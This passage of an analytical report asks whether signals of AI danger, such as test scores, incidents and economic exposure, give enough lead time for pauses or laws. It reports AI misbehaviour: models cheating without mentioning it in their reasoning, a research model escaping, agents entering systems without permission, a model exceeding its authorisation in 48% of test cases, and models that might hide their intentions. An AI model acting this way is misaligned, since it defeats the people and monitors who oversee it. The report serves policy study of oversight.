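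Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026 and dropped an earlier promise to pause training whenever its safeguards fell short. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its framework, because much of it dated from 2023 and dealt with risks that were then theoretical. New evidence is a good reason to revise a threshold, but if a company raises one just as its models approach it, that is a sign that the company is becoming less willing to stop.

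OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* has since argued for a stricter approach, in which companies should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Development would stop unless somebody produced evidence of safety, so gaps in measurement would no longer favour continuing, as they do when a threshold requires evidence of danger before stopping. OpenAI describes the full version as an aspiration, and the company would still be judging its own evidence unless outsiders had the power to reject it.

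### Signals that lead, lag or wait for an intervention

Tests of what models can do usually give early warning, because companies need time to put a new ability to use. For example, models' growing ability to reason without writing anything down could be an early sign of weaker monitoring. Better scores on research tasks could also provide early warning. These tests also produce more false alarms, because a model may never use an ability it shows in a test.

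Incidents, undetected errors and economic dependence are mostly lagging signals. By the time they are easy to measure, people have already lost some control or made correction harder. The share of research that AI leads rises after AI's abilities improve, but it may rise before human understanding declines.

The remaining signals appear only when someone tries to intervene. Until then, nobody knows whether a company will withdraw a profitable model, whether its customers will cope, or whether a rival will obey a limit. Drills, such as switching off a public service for an hour, can reveal part of the answer earlier, but participants who know the service will return have little reason to resist.

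| Condition | Indicator | Latest reading | Alarming reading | How it could mislead | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Cheats that the model's reasoning doesn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% in one small Google run | Reading the reasoning catches no more than watching actions | Omits cheats that nobody found | Leads |
| Seeing | Outside tests of unreleased models | At OpenAI, before public release | Outsiders can't test the strongest internal models | Access may be too shallow | Leads |
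| Stopping | Time from first forbidden action to full stop | Nearly 3 hours in September; OpenAI can now halt research models 35 seconds after an order | Longer than agents need to copy themselves elsewhere | Drills use behaviour that monitors recognise | Intervention |
| Directing research | Share of research that AI leads | 26% at Anthropic in August | Staff can't explain or redirect AI-led work | AI models supplied the ratings | In between |
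| Directing research | Speed of AI progress | Loss falling 7 times faster at OpenAI; no significant research speed-up in Google's October report | Faster progress that compute can't explain | Automation may not be the cause | Lags |
| Will | Economic exposure | 0.3% of US GDP, or 0.6% with the stock boom | A halt would cause a severe recession | Averages hide concentrated losses | Lags |
| Will | Company lobbying | Over $100 million for one network in 2025 | Popular limits repeatedly fail | Spending may not buy results | Leads |
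| Will | Public support for limits | 80% of Americans in 2025 | Regular users refuse to give up AI | People answer differently when the loss is real | Leads |
| Authority | Power to order or agree a pause | Antitrust lawsuit after calls to slow down | Courts block a pause, or companies ignore an order | Legal powers may fail in practice | Intervention |

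## Would the signals come early enough to act on?

A signal is useful only if its lead time, the time between the signal and the point of no return, exceeds the response time. The response time includes noticing the signal, agreeing on what it means, deciding and acting.

For an indicator that doubles at a steady rate, the lead time depends on when people start to respond. Suppose the indicator doubles every d months, correction becomes infeasible once it reaches a critical level, and people respond when it reaches a fraction f of that level. Then

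lead time = d × log₂(1/f)

If people respond when an indicator reaches a quarter of its critical level, two doublings remain. That gives them 8 months if the indicator doubles every 4 months, and 14 months if it doubles every 7.

Suppose a government needs 18 months: 2 to notice the signal, 4 to agree on what it means, 6 to pass a law and 6 to enforce it. To finish by the time the indicator reaches the critical level, the government has to start when the indicator is at or below about 4% of that level if it doubles every 4 months, or about 17% if it doubles every 7. Few legislators would vote for strict limits at 4% of the critical level while experts still disagreed about where that level was.

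Errors quickly reduce the lead time. If a government starts acting when the indicator is at 17% of the critical level and expects it to double every 7 months, it plans for about 18 months of lead time. If the indicator speeds up to a doubling every 4 months, the government has only about 10. If the critical level is a quarter of what experts thought, it also loses two doublings of lead time.

### How long responses take

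In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits CFCs, in 1987, before researchers had settled what caused the hole. The discovery of the hole was a clearer signal and probably helped bring about the treaty, but it came 11 years after the first warning.

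Governments also discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for 13 years before agreeing, on 21 November 2026, to start drafting rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in July 2026 postponed some of them to December 2027 and others to August 2028. The amendment became law eight months after the Commission proposed it, so the EU can legislate fairly quickly when enough of its members want to.

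Small groups can act even faster. Biologists raised concerns about gene splicing in 1973 and voluntarily stopped some experiments in 1974, and the US had safety rules by 1976. In September 2026, OpenAI paused work on its strongest models the same day one of them escaped.

The table shows how early each kind of response would have to start if an AI indicator were doubling:

| Response | Time taken | Latest start, doubling every 7 months | Latest start, doubling every 4 months |
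|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaty | 13 years | 0.00002% of the critical level | Under a billionth of 1% |
| First EU duties for high-risk AI | 6 years 8 months | 0.04% | 0.0001% |
| US rules on gene splicing | 3 years | 3% | 0.2% |
| EU amendment | 8 months | 45% | 25% |
| OpenAI's September pause | 1 day | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Work on a treaty that took as long as the ozone treaty would have to begin before anyone could detect the signal. A company can wait until almost the last moment to pause, but its pause wouldn't bind anyone else. Governments can act within days if they already have the legal powers they need, as many did when they closed schools in March 2020.

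### How far forecasts have missed

Good forecasts could make up for slow institutions, because a government that knew a signal was coming could start before it appeared. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. Most were too slow:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
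| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

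The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on world events, made the largest errors. AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. Anyone planning a response could use that range, since planning for the six-month end makes starting too early more likely than starting too late.

Forecasts over shorter periods have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. This error matters because hacking is one of the abilities that governments most need to anticipate.

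Choosing different forecasters may not help much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with subject experts on 38 questions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics, and found them about equally accurate overall.

Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, is a good test of lead time. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote its 50 original problems, often spending weeks on each. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5% according to a Chinese news report, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), or 6.3% according to *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025). Epoch AI, which runs the test, had written that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored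 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

If a government with an 18-month response time had started on the day of the launch, it would have finished in January 2027, four months too late. Solving these problems isn't dangerous in itself, but scores on tests of dangerous abilities could rise just as fast.

The test also had faulty problems. In June 2026, after an audit, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 and removed seven. Models had scored 13% and then 38% before the audit, and those scores may have been too low because some correct answers were marked wrong. If so, AI was closer to a perfect score than the results showed, and the lead time was shorter than it seemed.

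AI scores on a newer test are now about where they began on Tier 4. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open problems and a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems and the others solved none. If scores rose as they did on Tier 4, AI would solve nearly all of the problems by the end of 2027. But nobody knows how hard these problems are, whereas the Tier 4 problems were written by people who knew the answers.

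### Smoke without a fire alarm

Long before these results, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) that no sign would ever convince everyone that AGI was close. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, where Barnett now works.

He starts with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students alone in the room reported the smoke 75% of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported it. A student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it only 10% of the time.

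Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't want to look frightened, so they try to appear calm and are reassured by how calm everyone else looks. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky expects AI to produce many warning signs but none that people will agree on, because they can always reply that a task turned out to be easier than it looked. Many said this about chess after a computer beat the world champion in 1997. Even inventors misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky doesn't count inventions that experts wrongly expected soon, as a fair test would.

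The years since 2017 mostly support him. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as signs people once proposed, and notes that AI has achieved them without wide agreement that AGI is near. Even the Tier 4 results can be read in different ways. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model apparently solved one problem by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. But Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said the AI's solution was close to his own.

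A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gives an example of an event that comes with no warning. Someone rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the expected number of rolls still to come is 20, and the earlier rolls don't help predict when the 1 will come.

An event that requires several steps gives more warning. Suppose it takes five breakthroughs in order, and each has a 5% chance of arriving in any month once the previous one has arrived. A government that needs 18 months to respond and starts after the fourth breakthrough will be too late 60% of the time. Starting after the third lowers that to 23%, and starting after the second lowers it to 6%. But after the second breakthrough the event is still five years away on average, so most people would think a government that started then was overreacting.

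### Thresholds that nobody can see

Barnett is pessimistic for a different reason. Governments may learn where a threshold was only after they have passed it. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict what a model will be able to do before training it, or how to measure whether a system could drive dangerous AI research by itself.

People can measure the indicator but not the critical level, so they can't calculate f. Suppose an indicator doubles every 7 months and its critical level is somewhere between 100 and 10,000. A government that needs 18 months to act has to start when the indicator reaches 17, in case the critical level is 100. If the critical level turns out to be 10,000, the government will have started more than five years before the point of no return, nearly four years earlier than necessary.

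Barnett still wants governments to track AI capabilities through mandatory reports, outside audits and resident inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. This is consistent with his pessimism, because measurements can show how fast AI is changing even if they can't show how much time is left. They can also narrow the range of possible critical levels. If research showed that the critical level was at least 1,000, the same government could wait almost two years longer, until the indicator reached 170.

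### Concern that builds gradually

Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, replied to Yudkowsky that even fire alarms don't work the way he describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment that added an alarm, people surrounded by calm actors still stayed in the room. She thinks alarms mostly work by waking people up or by giving someone in authority a reason to order everyone out.

Grace thinks that people usually respond to danger gradually. Evidence accumulates, a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early, and others join them. She cites climate change, gene splicing and the ozone layer as examples. The closest thing she found to an alarm about the ozone layer was a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which seems to have led several countries to ban CFCs.

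These cases show that people can respond without an alarm, but are weaker evidence that people will respond in time. The amount of CFCs in the air roughly doubled between the 1974 warning and the 1987 treaty. Over the same 13 years, an indicator that doubles every seven months would have doubled 22 times.

Grace's most useful point is that people build fire alarms, deciding in advance how much smoke will set off the siren and what everyone should do when they hear it. Nobody looks frightened for writing such a rule long before a fire, or for following it later. She suggests, not entirely seriously, that alarms should sound from every building when GPT-7 arrives, until the authorities have checked that it is safe.

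### What the accidents of 2026 changed

Small accidents might persuade people when test scores don't. AI safety researchers call an accident a warning shot if it is alarming enough to change what people do but small enough to recover from. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 partly tested whether small accidents can persuade people.

OpenAI learned something from it within about two months. *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test, built by OpenAI, of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorised to do. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when run without the safeguards used in products. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September, never did so in the test.

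That is a large improvement on the test, but the test was modelled on one accident, and another OpenAI research model still escaped later that month.

The incidents also helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown, but President Trump dismissed such warnings, and in November Amodei was still only proposing legislation. So far the accidents have sped up companies' responses much more clearly than governments'.

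A warning shot gives less time to act when the danger is growing faster. Suppose that when a small accident happens, the risk of a catastrophic one is 5% a year, and that responding takes 18 months. If the risk stays the same, there is a 7% chance of a catastrophe during those 18 months. If it doubles every four months, the chance is 41%.

Some dangers may also arise without a smaller accident first. A model that had learned to hide its intentions from its developers might cause no visible accident until it could do serious damage.

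### Does slow adoption leave time?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people will have decades to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. Adoption can happen only as fast as people, organisations and laws change. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity, because their owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. Safety rules slow adoption further where mistakes can kill people, as in hospitals.

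Todd's scoring gives this argument some support. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, even though they badly underestimated its abilities. AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, which was more than the 4% most forecasters had expected but still a small share.

Suppose the share doubles every 18 months and society can no longer withdraw AI once it reaches 50%. The share would then take almost five years to rise from 5.7% to 50%, and a government that needed 18 months to respond could wait until it reached 25%. If adoption is this slow, ordinary legislation has a good chance of taking effect in time.

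This argument applies best to dangers that require wide adoption, such as economic dependence, and is much weaker for dangers inside AI companies. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would not have delayed the Hugging Face attack, because an unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that a capable system isn't necessarily a powerful one, because people decide what it can access, and defenders can use AI too. They therefore want governments to focus on resilience, so that society can absorb accidents and attacks. But limits on access help only if they hold, and the agents in July got into systems without permission.

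### False alarms and missed ones

Doubtful signals force people to choose between two kinds of mistake. Let F be the cost of responding to a false alarm and M the loss from ignoring a real one. If the response works, it is worth making when the probability that the alarm is real is above

F ÷ (F + M)

If missing a real alarm would do 50 times as much harm as responding to a false one, people should respond whenever the probability that the alarm is real exceeds about 2%. If the two mistakes would be equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. Much of the disagreement about when to act is therefore about how much worse a missed alarm would be than a false one, and someone who thinks extinction is possible will respond to signals that others reasonably ignore.

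The formula treats each alarm separately, but people remember false ones. If a government responds to alarms that are 2% likely to be real, about 49 out of 50 will be false. If the government loses 5% of its remaining supporters with each false alarm, only 8% will be left after 49. Responding to a false alarm can also do harm by delaying medical treatments or helping a rival that doesn't stop.

Weak signals justify responses that are reversible and sacrifice little. OpenAI's two-week pause in August is a good example, because the company would have lost little if its early evidence had been wrong. A worldwide halt would mean much larger losses, so most people would want stronger evidence for it.

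### Acting early or agreeing on triggers

Because reliable signals are lacking, Barnett proposes taking fairly cheap measures before any signals appear, such as keeping track of chips. These measures keep restraint possible without stopping anyone from building AI.

Preparation also makes the available signals more useful. If a government has already written the law and trained the inspectors, its response time might fall from 18 months to 6. If an indicator doubles every 4 months, the government could wait to act until it reaches 35% of the critical level instead of 4%. If the indicator doubles every 7 months, the government could wait until 55% instead of 17%. By then the evidence would be stronger and false alarms less common.

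Legislators could instead agree on a trigger in advance, as Grace's fire alarm designers do. They might vote today for a strict limit that applies only if a model passes a particular test, because they think no model will pass it, or at least not while they are in office. If one does, they don't have to negotiate the limit under pressure from companies that are about to profit from the model.

Triggers have three main weaknesses. The test can be faulty, as Tier 4 was. A company can keep a model's score just below the limit or influence the test. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4. There is no sign that this helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen. But a legal trigger should use a test that no AI company can see or fund. And people can change a trigger when a model gets close to it, as companies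 have already done with their own safety policies.

The two approaches work best together. Governments can take the cheap measures now, because those measures don't depend on a signal, and set triggers for the expensive ones. A trigger that takes effect unless legislators vote to stop it would be harder to ignore than one that only requires them to debate.

### How much warning each signal gives

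The evidence suggests very different lead times for different signals:

| Signal | Likely warning | Why |
|---|---|---|
| More work depends on AI | Years | Adoption is slow, and surveys can track it |
| Fewer people can work without AI | Years | Professions lose skills mainly as people retire, though students may never learn them |
| Small, hidden sites can train stronger models | One to several years | Better algorithms take time to close a large gap, but nobody knows its size |
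| Public support for limits falls | Months to years | Polls can show the trend, but not what people would do in a crisis |
| Scores rise on tests of dangerous abilities | Months | Tier 4 went from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months |
| AI leads more AI research | Months | Anthropic's estimate rose from under 1% to 26% in six months |
| Models' written reasoning reveals less | Months at most | The problem also hides the evidence of how bad it is |
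| Small accidents happen | Months, or none | The first serious accident could be the catastrophe |
| Someone trains or publishes a catastrophically dangerous model | None | The event is itself the point of no return for preventing the model's existence or recalling its weights |
| Variance rises in AI or economic data | None that anyone could rely on | Records are too short and conditions change too fast |

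These are judgements, and the ones about years are the least certain, because an advance in AI could speed up adoption too. A company could also stop using human staff much faster than they retire.

Months of warning are enough for a company to pause or for a government to use powers it already has, but not to negotiate a treaty, train inspectors and find the world's AI chips. For the dangers that develop inside AI companies, that work would have to be mostly finished before the signal appeared.
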